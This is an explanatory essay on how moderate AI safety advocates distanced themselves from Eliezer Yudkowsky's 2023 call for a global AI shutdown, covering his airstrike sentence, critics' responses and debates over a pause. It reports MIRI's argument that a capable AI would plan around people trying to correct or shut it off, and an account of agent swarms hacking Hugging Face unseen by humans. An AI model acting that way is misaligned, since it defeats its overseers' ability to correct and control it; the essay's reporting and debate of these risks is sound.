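# How moderate AI safety advocates distanced themselves from calls to shut AI down

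## Who counts as moderate and what distancing means

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including the possibility that a future AI system could kill every human being. People who take this possibility seriously agree about much of the danger but disagree, sometimes bitterly, about the remedy. Some want governments to halt the most advanced AI development everywhere, and to use military force if a country defies the halt. Others want safety testing, legal liability, better safeguards inside the companies, or a pause that begins only when a particular warning sign appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity, called for a worldwide shutdown in TIME magazine in 2023. Since then, people who want less than a shutdown have been telling the public, politicians and one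 another that they don't share his position.

Outsiders tend to miss the split between Yudkowsky, who wants the whole AI industry to stop, and Dario Amodei, who runs one of its largest companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Africanews, in a guide to the AI debate, lists both men among the "doomers". Texas Public Radio, in *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), groups them under effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. People whose views fall between the two men's therefore have an obvious reason to explain where they stand.

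### The argument for extinction

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a fairly complete version of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work together at MIRI.

The argument starts from the claim that AI progress has no special reason to stop at human ability. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and could outplay any human within three days. Computers run faster than brains, engineers can add more of them, and an AI that is good at AI research can help build its successor.

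A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep working towards an outcome when things go wrong. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about winning but still adjusts its plan to whatever its opponent does. A similarly competent system working outside chess would plan around people who tried to correct it or switch it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach its goal while it is off.

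The argument depends mainly on the claim that developers cannot choose an AI's goal. Instead of writing a modern AI line by line, they adjust a huge network of numbers until its outputs look right, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what the network will aim at in a new situation. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with certain consequences, but never comes to care whether you live. On this view, testing helps less than one would hope, because good behaviour in the lab, where a system has no chance of seizing power, is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has that chance. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would also have uses for the energy and matter that humans need to stay alive, and it could take them without hating anyone, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

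MIRI concludes that extinction is the default outcome. Its research leadership puts the chance "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. MIRI asks for an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence. Its first priority is an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, legal protocols and chain of command that would let governments shut down the most advanced projects.

Much of this is common ground. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the main philanthropic funder of AI safety work, argued in his Cold Takes post *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely by default "in the absence of specific countermeasures". A large part of the disagreement is about how much such countermeasures could achieve. MIRI sees no viable quick fixes. Someone who thinks that even patchy countermeasures could remove a good share of the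 risk has a reason to spend a career getting companies to adopt them.

This reasoning concerns a machine that nobody has built, and the evidence from existing machines is mixed. Texas Public Radio reports that in the summer of 2026, swarms of agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). MIRI's position that weak systems reveal little about strong ones makes it hard for reassuring results from weak systems to count against the theory. It also means that alarming results from those systems should support the theory less than people sometimes assume.

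### Estimates of p(doom)

People in the field express their worry as p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The estimates run from a few percent to near certainty. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and half of them answered 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this figure but criticizes the survey, blaming the wording of the question for inflating the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in creating modern AI, has said 10 to 20 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99 percent.

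These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Amodei had earlier given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

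These figures do not show who is moderate, partly because they measure different things. Hubinger was talking about literal extinction within ten years, Amodei about an unspecified range of bad outcomes, and MIRI about a world in which governments do not act. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Even perfect estimates would not show what the people giving them want done.

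### Moderates and maximalists

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them, offers a better dividing line. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he sorted people who worry about existential risk by the kind of change they work for. He called himself a moderate because he spends his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement", assuming a low safety budget, and on persuading companies to raise that budget a little. His "radicals", among whom he named MIRI and the campaigners of PauseAI, advocate costly restrictions on how anyone develops AI.

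AI control, which came up in the discussion under the LessWrong copy of the post, is one example of a measure that places little burden on companies. It means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it might be working against its operators. A company can add such safeguards while it continues building superintelligence, which a worldwide ban would prohibit, so the two kinds of proposal meet very different resistance.

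Several readers disliked the labels. One pointed out that if everybody agreed AI was about to kill them, few would call stopping it radical, so the word implies that the risk is overstated. That objection is fair, and "moderate" has the opposite problem, because it sounds sensible before anyone has made an argument. Other readers proposed "marginalists" and "reformers", or the old left-wing pair of reformers and revolutionaries. "Maximalist" is somewhat better than "radical" for people who demand an indefinite or worldwide halt, usually because they are nearly certain of catastrophe. It describes the size of the demand and leaves open whether the demand is wrong.

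"Moderate" also has to cover more people than Shlegeris had in mind. He admitted that he had mostly equated being a moderate with working with people at AI companies, and that moderates could just as well push for very modest regulation. Someone who wants mandatory testing or a liability law, or who would support a pause if a model showed an agreed dangerous ability, is asking for much more than cheap company measures but much less than a global stop.

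### Belief, demand and tactic

One commenter under the post pointed out that "moderate" can describe either what a person believes or the strategy they follow, and a person who is moderate in one sense need not be moderate in the other. Strategy covers both what people ask for and how they press for it, so there are three things to distinguish: a person's belief about how likely catastrophe is, the policy they demand, and the tactics they use, which range from meeting quietly with a company's engineers to blocking its front door.

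Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is moderate in his beliefs and tactics but not in his demands. A note beside his entry on PauseAI's page of estimates attributes "the remaining 60%" largely to "we can pause", which implies a probability of doom of about 40 percent, far below MIRI's figure. Yet his organisation demands a halt to the most powerful systems, which puts him with the maximalists on policy. It campaigns through lawful protest, an ordinary political tactic.

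Conversely, some people who are pessimistic about AI risk take moderate positions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee in September 2026. The same day, Axios quoted him as expecting that humanity would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. Many maximalists could agree with that, but Christiano took it as a reason to work from inside the company. Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, but he still works on cheap measures.

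MIRI combines an extreme belief and an extreme demand with the tactics of a think tank. Its staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a proposed international agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they published through a scholarly AI association. Critics who object only to sit-ins and blockades have no complaint against such a paper, but those who think a global ban is unwise still object to its contents.

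When someone thinks AI may well kill everyone but asks for better test reports, people may suspect that the person has softened the message to seem reasonable, rather than judged that better reports would help. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who say less than they believe, expecting the weaker claim to prepare the public for the stronger one. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that the public treats as open to discussion.) The essay argues that nobody controls public opinion well enough to use this strategy. This is a good warning, but it doesn't help an observer identify who is using the strategy, because a sincere moderate and a strategic one may publish the same words.

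### The organisations

By its own account, MIRI was the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem, more than twenty years ago, and it now thinks the problem is not on track to be solved in time. MIRI (2025) set out a strategy of working out how to halt superintelligence and taking the plans to policymakers, so Texas Public Radio's 2026 description of MIRI as focusing on mathematical approaches to safe AI is out of date.

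The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, organised the May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy, so people with very different demands could support it, and MIRI quotes it in support of its own case. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk.

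The campaign groups PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI all fear that AI could cause human extinction, and they differ most visibly in method. PauseAI holds lawful protests for a pause, Stop AI uses civil disobedience in support of a permanent stop, and ControlAI lobbies legislators.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the main philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has directed more than $4 billion to all its causes since 2014, working closely with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Because it is so large, its decision not to support a group has consequences that an individual's disapproval does not. Its co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded that company with her brother Dario.

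### What distancing is

Distancing means publicly separating oneself from an ally's claims, demands or conduct. Someone may publicly disagree with the ally, or circulate a rival statement, such as an open letter with a softer demand, so that people can express their worry without endorsing the stronger one. Organisations can refuse to endorse or fund a book, a bill or a campaign, and they can exclude people from a job, a coalition or an online group. The strongest form is condemnation, which declares that what the ally said or did was wrong and perhaps dangerous. Refusals are the hardest form to document, because funders seldom explain why they turn down an application, and a person who declines to sign a letter may only have been busy.

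Honest disagreement is the first motive to consider, because it explains a lot and commentators in a feud quickly forget it. A person who believes that company safeguards could work and that a global ban is unattainable will say so without any ulterior motive.

A more practical reason for distancing is to keep access to the people one wants to influence. Shlegeris, who tries to persuade company staff, says one benefit of his position is that he does not need to ally with activists and can say harsher things in private. Advisers to governments have a similar interest in staying welcome. This motive can gradually become sincere disagreement with the activists. A commenter under the same post argued that the more time people spend with company staff, and the friendlier they become, the harder they find it to see those staff as doing harm. The commenter compared this to regulators drifting towards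 the industries they regulate.

The remaining motive is fear of being labeled a doomer. Africanews reports that investors and officials who want AI to go faster denounce what they call a well-financed doomsday "cult". Rival factions use "AI Doomers" as an insult. After Coxon's resignation, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". These attacks lump supporters of testing rules together with supporters of a worldwide shutdown, which gives the first group a strong incentive to distance itself publicly from the second. People rarely say that this is their motive, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial and comes from the timing and audience of their statements.

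Moderates can disagree with radicals without distancing themselves from them. In a footnote, Shlegeris attributes part of his difference with the radicals to specialisation and most of the rest to disagreement about the risks and the remedies. He adds that he is excited about many radical projects, that some of his best friends work on them, and that he can imagine joining in. The body of the post comes closer to distancing when it claims that moderate work is better for a person's reasoning, which Yudkowsky scornfully rejected. If Shlegeris had taken the same opinions to a Senate office to show that he was not one of the radicals, that would have been distancing, even though his beliefs and demands were unchanged.

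## The 2023 TIME op-ed and its airstrike sentence

The public quarrel began with a letter that Yudkowsky refused to sign, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called for a pause of at least six months on all systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control of civilisation, so people could sign while believing only some of them. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any compliant system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

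FLI said it did not want to halt AI development in general, but it wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies failed to agree on one quickly. It also wanted governments to track large pools of computing power. More than 31,000 people eventually signed its open letter.

### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky's reply appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023. He said he respected the signatories and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought they were understating the danger and asking for too little. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty. Engineers normally learn from failed attempts, but he expected nobody to survive a failure here.

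Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce a new model, with no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. He considered exempting systems that work only on biology and never learn from internet text, but said he would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters.

Governments would also shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall over the years because programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, so a fixed cap would allow more and more capable systems. Governments would track every GPU sold and make agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad.

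If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph he asked diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing "a full nuclear exchange". He said allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

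The FLI letter contains milder versions of much of this, including a moratorium, government compulsion and the tracking of computing power. Yudkowsky added an unlimited duration, a refusal to allow exceptions and the use of force against countries that had never agreed to a ban. Most of the argument that followed was about the use of force.

### The question at the White House

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing within a day. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter who raised it as Peter Doocy, and the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records the exchange. Doocy first asked about the pause letter. Jean-Pierre said that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed many of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

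Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and remarked on his delivery. He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that there was a process, then thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for bringing up "a little more serious topic", an American journalist detained in Russia.

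Several people who worried about AI compared the laughter at the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts joke about an approaching comet. Some of them also counted the briefing as a success, because a day earlier nobody had been asking the president's spokeswoman about Yudkowsky's prediction. But the op-ed was laughed at, while the letter had received a serious answer, and neither produced any commitment. Nobody at the briefing mentioned airstrikes, so people were laughing at Yudkowsky's prediction rather than his proposed remedy.

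### Strikes on countries that never signed

Some readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears liked his op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, because it was frank. One reader of the LessWrong copy did not expect governments to act on it soon, but was glad that Yudkowsky had spelled out how much he was asking of the world. The same reader had seen outsiders suspect that the FLI letter was a ploy by companies losing the AI race, and thought the op-ed was much harder to read that way.

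Others could accept a treaty but not the airstrikes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter defended the policy, saying that treaties "with teeth" are plausibly necessary. A critic replied that this phrase hid Yudkowsky's actual proposal to attack any country that built large enough systems, whether or not it had signed. Unlike a signatory, a country that stays out of a treaty has not accepted the penalties for breaking it.

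Defenders compared Yudkowsky's proposal to arms control. They argued that if a country refused to join the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built the weapons, other countries would surely respond, first with diplomacy, then with sanctions, and in the end plausibly with force. In their view, Yudkowsky was unusual only in stating openly what a serious ban implies.

This is a reasonable guess about how governments would behave, but the convention is a weak precedent for it. The convention has no provision for bombing anyone. The Soviet Union joined it, then violated it for years with an enormous secret weapons programme, and no country attacked the laboratories because the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles.

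One forum commenter, who said he was frightened of advanced AI and supported treaties, called bombing Chinese data centers "suicidal" and the reasoning behind it insane. He granted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but not for someone who, like him, put it below 20 percent. A defender replied that even a 15 percent risk of extinction would justify being drastically more afraid of AI than of nuclear war.

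Neither of them could settle the matter by comparing estimates of doom. The policy is worth its cost if

(reduction in extinction risk) × (badness of extinction) > (added risk of nuclear war) × (badness of nuclear war).

As a hypothetical example, if the policy lowers the risk of extinction from 99 percent to 50 and adds 10 points to the risk of nuclear war, it is easy to accept. If it lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 and adds the same nuclear risk, the answer depends on how much worse extinction is than a war that leaves survivors. If the threat fails and the other country carries on, the policy removes no extinction risk and is not justified, however high that risk is. The most useful questions in the thread were therefore how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the AI risk the strategy would remove.

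Another critic tried to answer the second half of that question by imagining that Xi Jinping told the United States to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research within six months or see China bomb Silicon Valley's data centers. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1 percent. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums. They would probably hide their data centers and speed up their research, partly hoping that AI would help defend them against the attack. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would not have fallen in either case.

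Defenders objected that Yudkowsky had proposed a multinational treaty, not a threat by one country. The critic had already argued that if a nuclear power stays out of the treaty and negotiations with it fail, the members face the same situation as in the ultimatum to China. That seems right, and it means the threat of force works best when it is least needed, after all the big powers have joined and only small countries are left to deter. One defender hoped the big powers would join, expecting China's leaders to recognise the danger because "they aren't suicidal". He took "rogue datacenter" to mean the project of a reckless private group or a terrorist cell, but someone pointed out that such a group would still be operating on some country's territory.

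The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many better options, such as cutting off the supply of chips or spending trillions on alignment research. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky could support those measures too and reserve airstrikes for when they failed.

### The raids on Iraq and Syria

The best real examples raised on the forum were two Israeli airstrikes. In 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, and in 2007 they destroyed a suspected secret nuclear site in Syria. A commenter who raised both noted that neither led to war between the states, only to threats and proxy conflict. Yudkowsky also cited Osirak, and said that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

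These cases show that a country can bomb a foreign facility, because of what it might one day produce, without starting a general war. They show little about the case that worried the critics, a strike on a nuclear power. The commenter admitted that neither target belonged to a nuclear power, and another commenter pressed the point. In both raids a nuclear-armed state attacked one that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. By 2023 Russia had been waging war on Ukraine for a year, and nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

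The raids were also poor examples of treaty enforcement. A reader of a reposted copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that the Osirak raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The reader thought Israel had been right to carry it out, but added that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons by milder means, without ever signing an agreement to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

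Israel's attack on Iraq is an even weaker precedent because Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel did not, which is nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky had in mind. The UN Security Council condemned the attack. Historians disagree about whether it slowed Iraq's nuclear work or drove it underground, and there is a serious possibility that strikes on data centers would drive AI work underground too. The attack does show that a strong country with good intelligence can sometimes destroy a weak country's project and get away with it. A treaty against superintelligence would need that kind of enforcement in some places, but it would depend far more on what China, Russia and the United States did to one another.

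### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky published two clarifications on Twitter within two days. In the first, he answered people who said he had called for violence. He argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that a treaty that works may require sanctions or war. He thought honest writers should admit this, and that critics were punishing him for doing so. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and said he would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced bad housing rules.

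The distinction is sound, and it refutes the claim that he was inviting people to attack AI companies. It is a weaker defence of the airstrike. International law generally lets a state use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Without that approval, attacking a country for building computers it had never agreed not to build would require a very broad reading of self-defence. Governments would have carried out the airstrike, but whether it would have been lawful was part of the dispute.

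In a second clarification, Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that governments should be ready to destroy a dangerous data center by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The "risk of nuclear exchange" in the op-ed meant the risk that the other side would retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

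He defended the threat with an example in which Britain, the United States and China believe a Russian GPU farm might kill everyone, and have privately decided to destroy it whatever Russia does. The worst outcome is that Russia expects them to back down, goes ahead, and then retaliates, so they should announce their intention well in advance. This is ordinary deterrence reasoning, and it is sound if the allies would really strike. The reversed example with Xi Jinping casts doubt on that assumption, because a government that doubts the threat will ignore the announcement.

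Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that a declared intent to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He called his plan a last resort and did not expect governments to adopt it. He said that he expected everyone to die.

Yudkowsky's account of his own text is accurate. But a strike on a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war whichever side used nuclear weapons first, and he had put preventing human extinction from AI above preventing such a war. It was therefore correct to conclude that he would accept a high risk of nuclear war to stop AI, but not that he wanted to nuke other countries.

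### Two readers who granted the logic

Scott Aaronson distanced himself from Yudkowsky in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, but put little emphasis on the airstrikes. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending that year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, said he spoke only for himself. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, and that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause.

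He asked the signers of the FLI letter whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, why they had chosen six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been mocking GPT as unimpressive until the week before. Yudkowsky's side, he noted, could answer all four questions by saying that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, that six months is far too short but better than nothing, that scaling will be safe when people understand AI systems well enough to prove they will do no harm, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive.

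Aaronson therefore found the maximalist position more coherent than the moderate one, but he still didn't accept it. He could not fill in the steps between training GPT-5 and the death of every living thing. He could imagine such a story, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from some human stupidity, and he didn't see why the first should be a thousand times likelier. Because he disagreed about the probability of extinction, softer wording of the enforcement clause would not have persuaded him.

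Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long blog commentaries on AI news, was closer to Yudkowsky. He shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns, but with less confidence, and wrote that the proposal was the only sane one for anyone who fully held Yudkowsky's beliefs. He himself strongly supported slowing or stopping very large training runs and setting global limits, but didn't think this was humanity's only chance. He was also more optimistic than most people he talked to about a deal with China, because he thought a deal would be in the Communist Party's interest.

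Mowshowitz would have called for the same international ban but left out the article's two widely quoted sentences. He was unsure whether this would have been better, because the article had reached the White House and it is hard to know which parts of a blunt statement get attention and which only help opponents. He was more critical of Yudkowsky's decision to keep answering hostile hypothetical questions on Twitter afterwards, which Yudkowsky felt honesty required. Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise to post.

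On the Forum, people worried about more practical damage. One commenter expected the article to fail, hurt the field's credibility, and make it harder to work with people who wanted to use AI for good but were open to concerns about alignment. An AI developer objected to Yudkowsky's claim that many researchers expect a catastrophe and carry on anyway, and said that he and his colleagues were not monsters. Others showed the op-ed to friends to test whether it alienated them. One person sent it to four friends outside the field, and none was scandalised, though four reactions are weak evidence. One friend was puzzled about why an AI would want to kill people but favoured drastically slowing down, and another agreed that safeguards made sense but found the piece overwrought.

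### Tegmark's milder article

Four weeks later TIME published a second warning, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), which took its title from the comet film. According to its summary, a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it had become competent, not because it had become evil or conscious. Tegmark compared the danger to an asteroid with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which most people would want to do something about without having to accept that doom is nearly certain.

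A forum post recommended the article to newcomers as a more "palatable" version of the case, and added that Tegmark's reputation as a physicist would help. There is little evidence that Tegmark meant to correct Yudkowsky, although he headed the organisation whose letter Yudkowsky had refused to sign. The article's title is aimed at people who refuse to look at the danger, which plainly does not describe Yudkowsky. Readers drew the contrast between the two articles when choosing what to send their friends.

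### How opponents used the sentence

Journalists and critics of AI safety focused on the enforcement clauses from the start. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is lurid but close to what Yudkowsky wrote about priorities. The article objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own proposals might cause. That objection is legitimate, and several of his sympathisers had made it themselves.

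*Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, in the technology publication Pirate Wires, was less faithful to the text. It summarised Yudkowsky's plan as a proposal to track GPUs and "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters". Yudkowsky had written about being willing to destroy a data center in a country outside an international agreement. The summary omits the agreement, presents the willingness as a policy, and makes the target a country instead of a building.

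Some opponents also said both that AI safety advocates would get somebody killed by spreading such fears and that the advocates could not really believe those fears, because a sincere believer would already be committing violence. Mowshowitz pointed out that an advocate could not escape both charges, because advocating violence would confirm the first and opposing it would confirm the second.

The best-known use of the sentence came in June 2023 from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described believers in killer AI who wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. He said that their position was unscientific because nobody could test it, and that they were already calling for physical violence. He wrote that this justified questioning their motives,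 which he would not normally do. He suggested that some of them were paid to be pessimists and that the movement had become a cult.

Andreessen's argument about testing deserves an answer on its merits, but his argument about violence depends on blurring who had asked for what. He wrote about the movement as a group, and by his own description it included some of the people who had built the technology. Hardly any of its members had proposed airstrikes. The range of positions he described, from a ban to nuclear war, would have included Geoffrey Hinton and the FLI signatories, although the letter most of them had signed asked for a six-month pause.

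He also left out the distinction between a government enforcing a treaty and a person committing violence, and many readers would not have noticed. This made the airstrike sentence a practical problem for moderates. They could truthfully say they had never supported it, but to say so they had to bring it up and separate themselves from Yudkowsky.

### The same threat in a strategy paper

In March 2025, three much more establishment figures published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that also discussed attacks on data centers. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that no great power would allow a rival to gain a decisive advantage through AI or lose control of it.

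*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making an aggressive bid for dominance can begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with the rival's models or chips. It can then openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems and, if those fail, physically attack the data centers. The paper argues that this already describes the situation between the great powers, and that the threat would discourage reckless projects. To make the situation more stable, it recommends that states agree on which actions would bring which response and build data centers far from cities.

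This paper shares the central element of the airstrike sentence, that a state may bomb a rival's data center because of what the rival is training there, even if the rival has nuclear weapons and has signed no agreement. Few people concluded from it that Hendrycks belonged to a violent cult. Critics mostly asked strategic questions, such as whether a state could detect a dangerous project in time and whether the threat was clear enough to deter anyone.

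Part of the difference is framing. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in the language of deterrence, for national security readers who routinely discuss bombing other countries' facilities. Yudkowsky wrote for the general public, and he put the airstrike sentence in the same article as an email from his partner about her daughter's first lost tooth. A commenter in a later online discussion thought he could predictably have done better by framing the article for people in national security. It also helped that one of Hendrycks's co-authors was a former head of Google, who is hard to dismiss as a crank.

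But the two proposals differ, and every difference makes Yudkowsky's harder to accept. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described what rival states would do out of self-interest. In their scheme the trigger is a bid for dominance, and ordinary AI development continues, with the United States competing hard. They hoped that the threat would keep the peace. Yudkowsky told states what they ought to do for humanity. In his scheme any large training run is a trigger, including a commercial one in a harmless country, and the prohibition has no end date. He also told readers that stopping AI was more important than avoiding a nuclear war.

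The 2023 sentence probably owes much of its notoriety to its framing rather than to the airstrike itself, since serious people proposed much the same thing two years later and received polite disagreement. Resistance to the policy behind the sentence has more to do with the permanent worldwide ban that the airstrike was supposed to protect. That ban would have needed defending even if the op-ed had been written in calm, strategic prose.

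## The 2023 argument over whether to call for a pause

On 30 May 2023, two months after Yudkowsky's op-ed, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who feared AI but did not want the shutdown he called for could sign it.

The statement's signatories attracted more attention than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. AI professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

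Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which was aimed at companies like theirs, but they could sign the new sentence without giving anything up. People who thought a pause unwise, or airstrikes insane, could also now say in public that AI might kill everyone without having to defend either proposal. The statement was meant to make this easier. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help.

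The drawback was that the statement committed its signatories to no particular action. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, discussed guardrails, new institutions and cooperation on the scale of nuclear diplomacy, but the statement itself included none of these. The signatories had agreed that the problem was serious but still had to decide what to ask for.

### Waiting for a warning sign

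In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on whether to pause AI. Some contributors opposed any pause. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argued that safety research is almost inseparable from research on making AI more capable, so halting capabilities research would cripple safety research. Another contributor worried that a pause might never end, and that governments could sustain it only by building a global police state. One supporter wanted an immediate pause to cover the years it would take to negotiate an international treaty.

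An alignment researcher argued for a conditional pause, which would start only when a model showed a specified danger sign. The argument rests on four premises.

The first is that tests can detect danger in time. For example, the danger sign might be a model's ability to copy itself onto new computers and keep running without human help. Regulators could break this ability into smaller tasks and require a developer to stop once its model managed, say, 80 percent of them with 80 percent reliability. The developer could continue after showing that the risks from this ability would not arise.

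The second premise is that a late pause is more useful than an early one. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study, and the evidence of danger would be easier for outsiders to understand. Governments might therefore be willing to maintain the pause for longer, though the researcher was very uncertain about this.

Third, an immediate pause would get harder to maintain over time. The researcher estimated that the resources needed to build a world-destroying AI fall by half an order of magnitude a year, or about a factor of three. A legal limit on training runs would have to fall at the same rate, a hundredfold in four years. Eventually somebody would break the law, or governments would replace the pause with something else. Chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so developers could leap ahead when it ended. People in the field call this "overhang".

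The last premise is political. Hardly anyone objects to the principle that people shouldn't build very dangerous AI systems, and a conditional rule doesn't require any company to stop what it is doing now.

The researcher granted that an immediate pause is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to start too late. To reduce the risk of a late start, the researcher proposed setting the threshold for a pause very low. As for gaming, the researcher expected the leading companies to behave tolerably well in the short term, partly because their leaders had signed the extinction statement. The signatures were weak evidence of this, since signing did not require the leaders to give anything up.

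Surprisingly, the researcher tentatively ranked a permanent worldwide ban as the best option, perhaps combined with one closely monitored government project to build safe AI, and set it aside only because almost nobody thought it achievable. The researcher firmly rejected the view that smarter-than-human AI built soon would almost surely kill everyone, but the policy disagreement with maximalists was mostly about what governments could be persuaded to do.

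### Public pressure and bad politics

The same researcher opposed campaigning for public pressure, arguing that a mass movement could get across only about five words and would therefore demand an unconditional pause, whatever its founders thought. Companies would work on looking safe, and their safety teams might turn into compliance and public relations departments. Politicians, too, would focus on appearances, as when governments banned plastic straws. A loud controversy might also stop governments from passing rules they would otherwise have passed quietly.

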